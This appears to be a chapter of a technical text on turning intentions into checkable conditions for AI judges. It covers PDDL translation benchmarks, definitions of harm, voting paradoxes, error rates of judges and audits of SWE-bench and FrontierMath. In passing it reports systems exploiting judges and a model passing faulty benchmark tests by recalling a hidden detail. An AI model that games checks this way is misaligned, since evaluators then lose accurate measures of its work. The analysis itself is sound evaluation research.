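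Both figures are for models from 2024. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models translate planning tasks into PDDL, a language that lists a task's objects, starting facts and goal so a separate program can search for a plan. The tasks come from three toy settings, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% described a solvable task, but only 24.8% described the right task. The 34.2% figure is for Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, after training on the benchmark's own examples.

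In the benchmark by Zuo and colleagues, a translation may include implied facts or leave them out. With three blocks, for example, the goal "b3 on b2, b2 on b1" implies that b1 is on the table. Their program fills in such facts, turns each version into a graph of objects and facts, and tests whether the two graphs match, rather than simply comparing strings. The test still penalizes extra type labels, such as "b1 is a block", which models often added to settings that did not use them. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored these labels, so part of the low score reflects errors of form rather than misunderstanding.

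Newer models do far better. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, ran about 60 Planetarium problems per condition and let each model revise its translation up to twice:

| Model | Correct without a worked example | Correct with one worked example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

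The results are not directly comparable with those from 2024, because about 80% of the problems in the full Planetarium dataset contain more than 40 facts, while those that Rosa and colleagues used averaged about 18. Still, a designer should not assume that two in three translations will be wrong.

Detecting the remaining errors is harder. Rosa and colleagues' system accepted a translation only if it was valid, fitted the setting, led to a plan that a validator confirmed, and passed a language model's review. In the run without a worked example, the system accepted all 59 of GPT-5.5's completed translations, including 4 wrong ones. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of the reviewing model's verdicts by hand and agreed with only 13. The model had accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful translations and rejected 8 of the 17 faithful ones.

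Some requests cannot be translated because the formal language lacks the necessary terms. If a hospital's model has terms for "alive" and "can hear" but none for pain, any formula for "avoid causing pain" will be about something else. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested language models on 90 plain-language goals, half of which the supplied definitions could not express. Six models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of the 90 goals correctly, but each produced a formula for 2 to 4 of the 45 inexpressible ones. This happened much more often with an earlier prompt that did not list the reasons a goal might be inexpressible.

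All these tests use tasks where an expert can recognise the right formula, but nobody has such a formula for "do not harm the patient".

### Words with open boundaries

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discusses a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart distinguishes a word's core of settled meaning from a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Lon Fuller replied the same year with the example of a military truck that some residents want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but the rule's purpose may not extend to it.

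A judge has to return True or False for every object, so its designers must draw a line somewhere. They might define a vehicle as anything that has an engine and weighs more than 50 kg:

| Object | Verdict | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| Family car | False | none |
| Ambulance on a call | False | someone in the park may be dying |
| Truck on a pedestal | False | it never moves |
| Horse-drawn carriage | True | it can run people over |

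The designers can add an exception for each of these, but other cases will turn up. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart says this is because people who write rules can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee.

The second reason matters more for a judge. If nobody has decided whether the park should admit delivery robots, the intended objective doesn't cover them, so neither verdict is a false acceptance or a false rejection. The designers have to make that decision. A language model with a rubric (see "Judging text") can apply the word "vehicle" without a definition, but its verdicts then settle such cases without any written decision.

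### Conditions that the agent must leave alone

We can compare several definitions of harm by applying them to one case. A patient has a blood infection that will kill her if untreated. Her doctor gives her an antibiotic that cures the infection but permanently damages her hearing. Did the treatment harm her?

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, asked how a software agent could obey Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. They describe an agent that frees disk space, as instructed, by deleting irreplaceable files. They did not define harm itself. In their scheme, the user lists conditions for the agent to respect, each in one of two forms:

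- dont-disturb(C): the agent never changes C from true to false
- restore(C): if C is true at the start, it is true again when the agent finishes

Let C be "the patient can hear". The treatment violates both dont-disturb(C) and restore(C). If her hearing had failed for a day and returned before the treatment ended, the treatment would have violated only dont-disturb(C). A program can easily check either condition if it has a correct model of what each action does. It needs only the first and last states to check restore(C), but it needs the whole run to check dont-disturb(C).

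Neither condition accounts for the treatment having saved her life. The doctor could satisfy dont-disturb for both "she can hear" and "she is alive" by doing nothing, because the infection, not the doctor, would then kill her. The list also has to be complete. If it includes only life and hearing, the judge will accept a drug that destroys her kidneys.

### Comparing with what would have happened

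A different approach is to ask whether the patient would have been better off if the doctor had acted otherwise. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula. The harm of action a in context x, after outcome y, is:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here ā is a default action, U is the patient's utility, and the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default might have had. Each term is the amount by which the patient would have been better off with y*, or zero if she would have been worse off, multiplied by the probability of y*.

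Suppose her utility is 1 for a full recovery, 0.8 for survival with damaged hearing and 0 for death. The answer then depends on the default:

| Default action | Outcome under the default | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | death | max{0, 0 − 0.8} = 0 |
| An equally effective drug that spares her hearing | full recovery | max{0, 1 − 0.8} = 0.2 |

Both answers are reasonable, and the formula doesn't determine which one to use. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo as the default for measuring the harm of a medicine, and standard clinical practice for measuring the harm of a negligent decision.

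The formula can also separate treatments that have the same survival rate. In Richens and colleagues' main example, half of all patients die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. For 100 typical patients, with no treatment as the default:

| Patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| would have survived anyway, and survive | 50 | 40 |
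| would have survived anyway, but die | 0 | 10 |
| would have died, but survive | 30 | 40 |
| would have died, and die | 20 | 10 |

Each treatment leaves 80 of 100 patients alive, but treatment 2 kills 10 who would otherwise have lived. With utility 1 for survival and 0 for death, the expected harm is therefore 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1 for this reason.

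No clinical trial can produce this table, because nobody can both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated. A trial would show only that 50% survive without treatment and 80% with it. Those figures would also fit a treatment 2 that kills only patients who were going to die anyway (a harm of 0) or one that kills only patients who would have lived (a harm of 0.2). The figure of 0.1 depends on the assumption that the drug is equally dangerous to both groups. A judge that uses this definition therefore needs a causal model as part of its context, and outcome data can't fully confirm that model.

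The designers must also decide how much harm to allow. Suppose a third treatment saves everyone who would have died but kills 10 of the 50 who would have lived. It leaves 90 patients alive, more than either of the others. A judge that permits no harm rejects it, yet accepts doing nothing, which leaves 50 alive. Richens and colleagues avoid an absolute ban by subtracting λ times the harm from the utility, where λ expresses how much worse causing a loss is than missing an equal gain. The third treatment then scores 0.9 − 0.1λ against 0.8 for treatment 1, so it is better only if λ is below 1.

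### Asking what caused the loss

Measuring harm against what would have happened otherwise gives an odd result when someone else would have done the same thing. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a fatal overdose, and a colleague would have given the same one if she hadn't. The patient would have died either way, so if the default is that the first doctor does nothing, her overdose did zero harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) contrasts this kind of account with a causal one, in which a decision harms someone if it causes the harm. On the causal account, the first doctor harmed the patient because her dose killed him.

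*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using two conditions. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse than the one an alternative action could have led to, and that also falls below a default utility, which is a standard for how well off the person ought to be.

The designers must choose both the alternative and the standard for the patient with damaged hearing. If the standard is ordinary health, with utility 1, and the safer drug was available, the treatment harmed her. If the standard is what someone with a fatal infection can expect, say a utility of 0.3, the treatment did not harm her, whatever other drugs the hospital had. The second standard seems wrong if the doctor carelessly picked the more dangerous drug, but the first may count a doctor's best effort as harm whenever a better drug exists somewhere.

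Richens and colleagues reply that the counterfactual account can handle such puzzles with a causal analysis, and they give a more elaborate measure that tracks the path from action to outcome. The choice of account changes the verdict only in some cases. Every version requires the designers to supply utilities, a point of comparison and a causal model, and most arguments about harm are about these inputs.

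### Is a complete definition impossible?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove that nobody can specify harm completely if its definition lies outside the specification. The argument uses two quantities from information theory. Let O be the true classification of a case as harmful or harmless, and let I be the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) is the uncertainty about O, measured in bits. If half of all cases are harmful, it is 1 bit. The mutual information I(O; I) is the amount of this uncertainty that the specification removes. Young's theorem is:

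I(O; I) < H(O)

The established result is I(O; I) ≤ H(O), with equality when the specification determines the classification. Young's proof sketch gets the strict inequality by assuming that O must contain information the specification lacks because O is external to it, but this is what the theorem is meant to prove.

A program can contain a definition that came from outside it. Suppose a legislature sets a drink-driving limit of 80 mg of alcohol per 100 ml of blood. A program that contains the number 80 will classify every accurate reading exactly as the legislature intended. If half of all readings are over the limit, the entropy H(O) and the mutual information I(O; I) are both 1 bit, so the strict inequality I(O; I) < H(O) fails. It also fails when no case is harmful, because H(O) is then 0 and mutual information can't be negative.

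If every case on a finite list has a right verdict, a program that stores all the verdicts is a complete specification. But nobody knows all the verdicts for harm, and some cases may not have one yet.

Young also proposes I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of how well aligned a system is. A judge that reversed every correct verdict would get the highest score, 1, because anyone could recover the truth by reversing its answers. Young suggests estimating H(O) from how much people disagree over labels, but disagreement is a different quantity. If everyone agrees on which 500 of 1,000 cases are harmful, H(O) is still 1 bit.

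Young's examples are more persuasive than the theorem. A triage system told to "minimise harm" may have to choose between five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe ones. The instruction doesn't specify whether to minimise the total harm or the worst harm to any individual. Designers can make the instruction precise by choosing one, but they can't use information theory to decide which, and other people may object to either choice.

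### When reviewers disagree

The obvious way to settle disagreement is to take a vote, but a majority can contradict itself even when every voter is consistent. Suppose a message breaks a company's privacy rule exactly when it contains personal information and the person concerned has not agreed to share it. Three reviewers consider one message:

| | Personal information? | No agreement? | Breaks the rule? |
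|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Reviewer 2 | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority holds that the message meets both parts of the definition and that it doesn't break the rule.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that the trouble is not specific to majority voting. Suppose a group has to answer at least two basic questions and a third that combines them with "and". No method of turning individual answers into group answers can meet all of these conditions:

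- It works for every combination of consistent individual answers.
- It always gives a complete and consistent set of group answers.
- It gives everyone's answers the same weight.
- It decides each proposition only from the answers to that proposition, and by the same rule for all of them.

The table contains most of a proof. The last two conditions mean that the group's answer to a proposition can depend only on how many people accept it. Two reviewers accept "it contains personal information", two accept "there is no agreement", and two accept "it does not break the rule", so the group must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. Rejecting all three is also a contradiction, because the message would then break the rule without containing personal information.

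We can extend this to any larger odd number of reviewers by adding pairs in which one reviewer answers yes to everything and the other answers no. Each pair adds one yes vote to each of the three propositions, so their totals stay equal. With an even number of reviewers, half can accept a proposition and half reject it. The proposition and its negation then have equal support, so the group must accept both or reject both.

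In practice, the designers have to give up one of the conditions, usually the last. The judge rejects the message if the reviewers vote on the two parts separately and the results are combined, but accepts it if they vote only on whether the message breaks the rule. The designers face the same choice when they train classifiers on the reviewers' labels. A single classifier trained on the final label would learn to accept messages like this one, while two classifiers trained on the separate parts would together reject them. Voting on the parts makes the reasons for each verdict explicit, but it can produce a verdict that most reviewers oppose.

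### Impossibility theorems in ethics

Even one person's principles can conflict. The standard examples come from population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different numbers of people. Suppose a welfare of 90 is an excellent life and a life just above 0 is barely worth living:

| World | People and their welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 million at 90 | 900 million |
| B | the same 10 million at 91, and 990 million more at 1 | 1,900 million |
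| C | the same 1 billion people as in B, all at 2 | 2,000 million |

B seems better than A, since it benefits everyone in A and adds only people whose lives are worth living. C seems better than B, since it has more welfare and shares it equally. So C should be better than A, but many people find it absurd to prefer C, a vast population with barely tolerable lives, to A, a smaller one that flourishes. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the "repugnant conclusion". Later theorems show that no ranking of populations satisfies certain longer lists of plausible principles.

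Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, uses impossibility theorems to argue that a powerful AI system should not maximise a single exact score. Any such score ranks all outcomes, so it must violate some principle that people are very reluctant to give up. He proposes objectives that leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, or that assign probabilities to several rankings.

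One reply is that a principle may be wrong. Zuber and colleagues (2021), 29 philosophers and economists, argue in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* that a theory can imply the Repugnant Conclusion and still be adequate. If they are right, an exact score that ranks C above A is not necessarily defective. Another is that uncertainty doesn't remove the need to act. If a system leaves A and C unranked and does nothing, whichever world already exists continues, so the designers have in effect favoured the status quo. The theorems also matter little for a judge of refunds or spam, which never has to compare populations.

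A True-or-False judge can avoid the contradiction in a way that an exact score can't, but it may then accept, in steps, a change it would reject as a whole. Suppose J accepts a change if the new world seems no worse than the present one. It can accept a move from A to B and a move from B to C, but reject a move from A to C. A program can output these three verdicts without contradiction. But if J checks a system one step at a time, the system can go from A to C by way of B. To prevent this, the designers would have to give J the whole sequence and decide which of the three verdicts to give up.

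### Exact definitions that no program can apply

A condition can have a short, exact definition and no procedure for checking it. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program p that must never open a safe. Let B(p, t) mean that p opens the safe within t steps, which is decidable for any given t. The full condition is only a few symbols longer:

for all t, not B(p, t)

Suppose a program checks each even number above 2 and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program satisfies the condition "never opens the safe" if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to settle since 1742. The condition is clear and undisputed, but no judge can correctly check it for every program, as "Proving that a system always satisfies its judge" explains.

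Paul Christiano (2012), in *A Formalization of Indirect Normativity*, applies the same kind of exactness to human values. He avoids defining what is good and instead defines a process that would work it out. In outline:

1. Record a large amount of data about how a particular person responds to what they see and hear.
2. Define a model of that person as the simplest program that accounts for the data.
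3. Define an imaginary setting in which this model can deliberate for as long as it needs, with practically unlimited computing power.
4. Let the objective be whatever scoring of outcomes the deliberation finally produces.

If someone fills in the details, each step has a precise mathematical meaning, so what counts as "good" no longer depends on how anyone reads the word. But no program can carry out the second step in general. Suppose we have found a program of 1,000 characters that reproduces the data, while one of 900 characters is still running. The shorter program may reproduce the data tomorrow or run forever, and because the halting problem is undecidable, no general method can determine which. The third step adds a deliberation that no real computer could run.

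Christiano imagined an AI system that would reason about the definition without evaluating it and act on its best guess, much as mathematicians form opinions about conjectures they can't prove. A judge that used such a guess would halt, but its verdicts would only be estimates of what the definition implies. The definition also doesn't resolve the disagreement between people, since somebody has to choose whose deliberation counts.

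The halting problem doesn't make moral judgement impossible, though some writers argue that it does. In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) argues that machines which learn their moral principles from data can't be moral agents, because nobody can guarantee that they will always reach a decision. His example is a military drone that may fail to choose between two actions. The halting problem rules out a general test for halting, but designers can still build a particular machine that always stops, such as a drone that holds its fire if it has not decided within a second. Guaranteeing that the drone stops doesn't settle whether holding fire is morally right in that situation.

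### Retreating to a narrower condition

When designers can't compute the condition they want, they usually replace it with one that they can:

| Intended condition | Computable replacement | What the replacement misses |
|---|---|---|
| The program never opens the safe | It does not open the safe in its first million steps | It may open the safe one step later |
| The treatment does not harm the patient | It does not reduce any of ten listed measurements | Harm that none of the ten measures |
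| What the patient would want after unlimited reflection | What she chooses after an hour with a doctor | Reasons that she would have thought of later |

A computable replacement for "harm" should have explicit limits. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies the idea of counterfactual harm to software that helps experts classify things, for example by giving a doctor a shortlist of diagnoses. Under its definition, harm occurs only when the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the software. The user chooses a bound α, and the method looks for settings that keep the expected harm below it.

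For example, suppose a doctor working alone would diagnose 80 of 100 scans correctly, and the software would lead her to the wrong answer on 3 of those 80. The harm is 3% of all scans, so the software passes if α is 5% and fails if α is 2%. Correcting any of her 20 mistakes wouldn't change the result, because the definition doesn't let benefits offset harm. The method still relies on a causal model, since a doctor can't see the same scan for the first time both with and without help.

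This condition avoids most of the earlier difficulties because it is narrow. The default is the expert working alone, the only loss is a wrong diagnosis, and each scan has a correct diagnosis to compare with. The condition doesn't cover delayed treatment, a patient's distress at a false alarm, or a doctor's gradual loss of the skill to work without the software. A hospital that cares about these needs further conditions, and it should call this one "the rate of diagnoses that the software spoils" instead of "harm", so that nobody takes a pass to mean that the software does no harm of any kind.

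## Measuring how far the judge departs from the intention

A condition that a program can check, such as "none of these ten measurements gets worse", will differ from the intended objective in some cases. The designers can estimate how often by comparing the judge's verdicts with labels from people who know what the designers want.

### Counting both kinds of error

The procedure has three steps:

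1. Collect cases like those the judge will meet in use, whether or not it would accept them.
2. Have people label each case right or wrong according to the intended objective. They should see neither the judge's rules nor its verdicts, which could influence their labels.
3. Run the judge on the same cases and count false acceptances and false rejections separately.

A company that reviews only the outputs its judge accepted will never find a false rejection. Suppose instead that it labels 1,000 of its assistant's answers, with this result:

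| Label | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong | 40 | 760 | 800 |

The false-acceptance rate, *a*, is the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts, here 40/800 = 0.05. The false-rejection rate, *b*, is the share of right outputs that it rejects, here 20/200 = 0.1. Much of the literature, including *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), calls *a* the false positive rate and 1 − *b* the true positive rate.

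The judge's verdicts match the labels on 94% of the 1,000 answers, but that figure alone is a poor measure of how well the judge captures the intention. If only 10 of the answers were right, a judge that rejected every answer would match 99% of the labels.

### How many accepted outputs are right

Someone who receives an accepted output wants to know how likely it is to be right. Let p be the share of the system's outputs that are right. An output is right and accepted with probability p(1 − b), and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)a. The share of accepted outputs that are right is therefore:

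p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a)

In the example, this is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or about 82%. With the same error rates, the result depends heavily on p:

| p | Accepted and right, per 10,000 outputs | Accepted and wrong, per 10,000 outputs | Share of accepted outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 0.01 | 90 | 495 | 15% |

When p is 0.01, there are 99 wrong outputs for every right one, so the judge can accept more wrong outputs than right ones even if its false-acceptance rate, a, is small. Halving a would raise the share of accepted outputs that are right from 15% to 27%, while eliminating false rejections would raise it only to 17%.

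### Correcting a pass rate

People often report the share of outputs that a judge accepts as if it were the share that are right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates the resulting bias with a judge for which a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. This judge would accept 30% of the outputs from a system that is always wrong and only 90% from one that is always right.

If q is the share that the judge accepts, then q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a. Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper:

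p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b)

If the judge above accepts 60% of a system's outputs, the estimate is (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6, or 50%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes how to estimate a and b from a labelled calibration set. The estimate becomes unstable when a + b is close to 1. For instance, if 1 − a − b is 0.2, an error of one percentage point in q changes the estimate by five points.

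The error rates also have to match the system being judged. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one calibration for two systems can reverse their ranking. Suppose system A is right 60% of the time and system B 55%, and b is 0.1 for both, but a is 0.05 for A and 0.2 for B. The judge accepts 56% of A's outputs and 58.5% of B's. If the designers measure a only on A and use it for both, the corrected figures are 60% for A and 63% for B, so the worse system appears better.

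Statistical correction doesn't help if the judge detects nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge that checked AI agents handling transactions in a live service and detected only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. In one batch, the judge flagged nothing, although human review confirmed 23 defects. For such a batch, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an estimate of zero or less.

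### Trying again until the judge accepts

A common way to use a judge is to let the system keep trying until the judge accepts an output. Let s be the probability that the judge accepts any one attempt, so s = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a. For attempt k to supply a right answer, the judge must reject the first k − 1 attempts and then accept a right one, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1) · p(1 − b). Adding these up for N attempts gives:

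P(right answer within N attempts) = (p(1 − b)/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the same formula for a system that makes all N attempts and picks one of the accepted outputs at random. With p = 0.2, a = 0.05 and b = 0.1, the results are:

| Maximum attempts | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0% | 4.0% | 78.0% |
| 5 | 58.2% | 12.9% | 28.9% |
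| 10 | 75.0% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| no limit | 81.8% | 18.2% | 0% |

More attempts produce more answers, but 82% of the answers are right in every row, because N appears only in the second factor, the probability that the judge accepts something. The first factor is the share of accepted outputs that are right, which the previous formula gives.

This calculation assumes every question is equally hard. When difficulty varies, trying again can lower the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose p is 0.5 for half the questions and 0.01 for the other half. After one attempt at each question, 86% of the accepted answers are right, because most of them answer easy questions. If the system keeps trying until it has an accepted answer to every question, the share falls to 55%.

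In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that, in short programming tasks, the share of wrong programs among those the judge accepted rose with the number of attempts. They used each task's original unit tests as the judge and a larger hidden set of tests to identify the wrong programs. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers.

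Weaker models' accepted programs were also wrong more often. For some models, even unlimited attempts could not match the accuracy of GPT-4o's first attempt. Stroebl and colleagues then counted a correct program as a gain of 1 and a wrong accepted program as a loss of 4. The best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested this way. When the loss for a wrong program was large enough, it was best to make no attempts.

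Iyengar's measurements on one of the same sets of tasks seem to contradict this. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because the earlier one concerns the share of accepted programs that are right, while Iyengar's concerns the share of wrong programs that are accepted. Suppose the tests accept every right program, and the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. With Iyengar's false-acceptance rates, 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are right, compared with 97% of the strong model's. The strong model writes fewer wrong programs, but those it writes are more likely to pass. Designers therefore need to remeasure the false-acceptance rate, a, whenever they change the system.

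For judges that return a score, changing the threshold can help. Iyengar used 19 scoring models to judge wrong answers from two models, one stronger than the other. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the stronger model's wrong answers more often than the weaker model's. After Iyengar adjusted each threshold so that 90% of each answering model's right answers passed, only 9 did.

Asking more judges may not help, because they can make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Taking the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges instead of one call raised acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of science questions, however, majority voting reduced acceptance of wrong answers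 by a quarter.

False rejections do the most harm when there is only one attempt. Iyengar found that, on a set of real software tasks, discarding code changes that a model judge scored below 0.5 reduced the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

### How many cases are enough

A judge with false-acceptance rate a rejects all of n independent wrong cases with probability (1 − a)^n. For a = 0.01 and n = 300, this is about 4.9%. If the judge rejects 300 independent wrong cases, the designers can therefore say with 95% confidence that its false-acceptance rate is at most about 1%. The bound is approximately 3/n, so showing that the rate is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 wrong cases. If the judge accepts one of the 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

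All 300 cases have to be wrong outputs. If 2% of a system's outputs are wrong, the designers will need to label about 15,000 to find 300. The cases also have to be independent, because 300 rewordings of one harmful request mostly test the same mistake.

The bound applies only to cases from the same source as the sample. If the designers drew the sample at random from last month's customer messages, the bound doesn't apply to messages in another language or from people trying to fool the judge. It also doesn't cover a system that has learned to exploit the judge (see "Training a system against the judge").

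A bound of 1% may not be enough either. If only 1% of the system's outputs are right, with a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, then fewer than half of the accepted outputs are right.

### One deliberate mistake at a time

A random sample may contain no examples of a rare mistake, so designers can make some themselves. In mutation testing, programmers introduce small faults, called mutants, into a program to find out whether its tests detect them. A test suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test fails, and otherwise the mutant is "alive". To apply this to a judge, we take a right output and change it in one way that makes it wrong. For the sorted list [1, 1, 3, 4, 5], we can compare the full sorting judge with one that checks only the order:

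| Change | Output | Order only | Order and contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the last two items | [1, 1, 3, 5, 4] | False | False |
| Drop an item | [1, 3, 4, 5] | True | False |
| Replace 4 with 5 | [1, 1, 3, 5, 5] | True | False |
| Remove everything | [ ] | True | False |

Designers can test the judge by changing a correct output so that it becomes wrong. If the judge still returns True, they have found a specific gap between the judge and the intention. For an assistant that issues refunds, the designers could change the amount, the currency or the recipient. Someone must confirm that each change makes the output wrong. Swapping two equal numbers in a sorted list, for example, leaves the list unchanged, so the judge should accept it. Changes that preserve correctness, such as writing 13/2 instead of 6.5, are useful for finding correct outputs that the judge rejects.

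The share of mutants that survive does not estimate a, because the system may make different mistakes or make the same ones in different proportions. Designers should report the two figures separately.

Developers should also test the judge on a system that returns the same output for every input, such as an empty string or the sentence "It depends on your circumstances." A constant output may occasionally be right, as an empty list is when there is nothing to sort. But if the judge accepts "It depends on your circumstances" for 30% of questions and people accept it for 1%, the judge is accepting outputs that don't answer the question.

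### Scoring specifications written by AI

Mutation also helps when a language model writes the specification. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, scores specifications in Dafny, a programming language whose programs contain formal contracts that a verifier can check. The method starts with examples of inputs and their expected outputs, and measures two things:

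- correctness: whether the specification accepts the expected outputs
- completeness: how many altered outputs it rejects

The first detects false rejections, and the second detects false acceptances. Barr and colleagues use "complete" differently, to mean that an oracle has no false rejections.

One task was to count the substrings whose digits add up to their length. A specification that required only a non-negative count got a low completeness score because it would accept nearly any wrong count. Lahiri found that every specification people had labelled "strong" scored above 0.66 and every one they had labelled "weak" scored below it. These results were preliminary, and a different way of altering the outputs could move the dividing line. Like unit tests, the scores cover only the inputs that somebody included.

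The altered outputs also revealed gaps that the labels did not show. For a task about the elements that two arrays share, people had labelled a GPT-4 specification as strong, but an altered output, the array [4], showed that a more precise one was possible. Lahiri found at least two more such specifications.

*MutDafny* (2025) alters the program and leaves the contract unchanged. If the verifier still accepts the altered program, the contract may be too weak to exclude the fault. The researchers collected 147 kinds of alteration from tools for six other programming languages and ran their study on 118,458 pairs of original and altered programs. The method needs a working program to alter, but no example outputs. An accepted alteration may also be harmless, for example when it affects only something the designers don't care about.

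Endres and colleagues had earlier studied whether language models can turn plain-language descriptions into postconditions, which are conditions that must hold when code finishes. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), a later paper on AI agents that translate into Dafny, cites this work, Lahiri's scoring method and older research on mutating specifications.

### Audits of three widely used judges

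Benchmarks for AI systems contain judges, and researchers have audited several of them closely. The audits differ in what they examined:

| Benchmark | Cases examined | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks, chosen because a model often failed them | at least 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro | all 731 public tasks by an automatic filter, then 286 in depth | 200 tasks in one review, 249 in another |
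| FrontierMath | the whole set of 350 problems | 42% of the problems |

SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from open-source Python projects. The system receives a description of a problem and must change the code to fix it. The judge is a set of tests taken mostly from the original human fix. Three software engineers reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. For example, one set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the task description didn't mention, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In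 another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI chose tasks that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, not counting any faulty tasks among the other 362. This selection also makes false rejections easier to find than false acceptances, because a wrong solution that passes its tests counts as a success. OpenAI does not describe any outside check of these results.

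The audit also found that a system can pass a faulty test for a bad reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit, in which an automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decisions. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review, in which five engineers checked each of the 286 tasks, found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI organised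 both reviews, and neither covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

This audit also looked for false acceptances. In 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers judged the main fault to be tests that let incomplete solutions pass, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents. The best reported score on the benchmark had reached 80.3%. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 72.6 percentage points of that score, so at least 7.7 points must come from broken tasks.

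FrontierMath, by the research organisation Epoch AI, contains very hard mathematics problems with definite answers. In May 2026, a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models ranked in a similar order on the corrected set, but all scores were higher. We would expect higher scores if many of the errors had caused false rejections.

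Epoch reviewed its own benchmark and has published only 12 of the problems, so outsiders can't repeat most of the review. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) gives the same totals but takes them from Epoch. Keeping the problems private stops systems from learning the answers in advance, but a commenter on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* complained that readers can't easily assess a benchmark they can't see.

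A proof checker removes some but not all of these errors. Epoch AI uses Lean to check the proofs for a newer set of 68 mathematics problems. Fifty of the statements came from an existing project, and AI translated the other 18 into Lean. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* says that Epoch AI's staff are not Lean experts and that the translations may contain errors.

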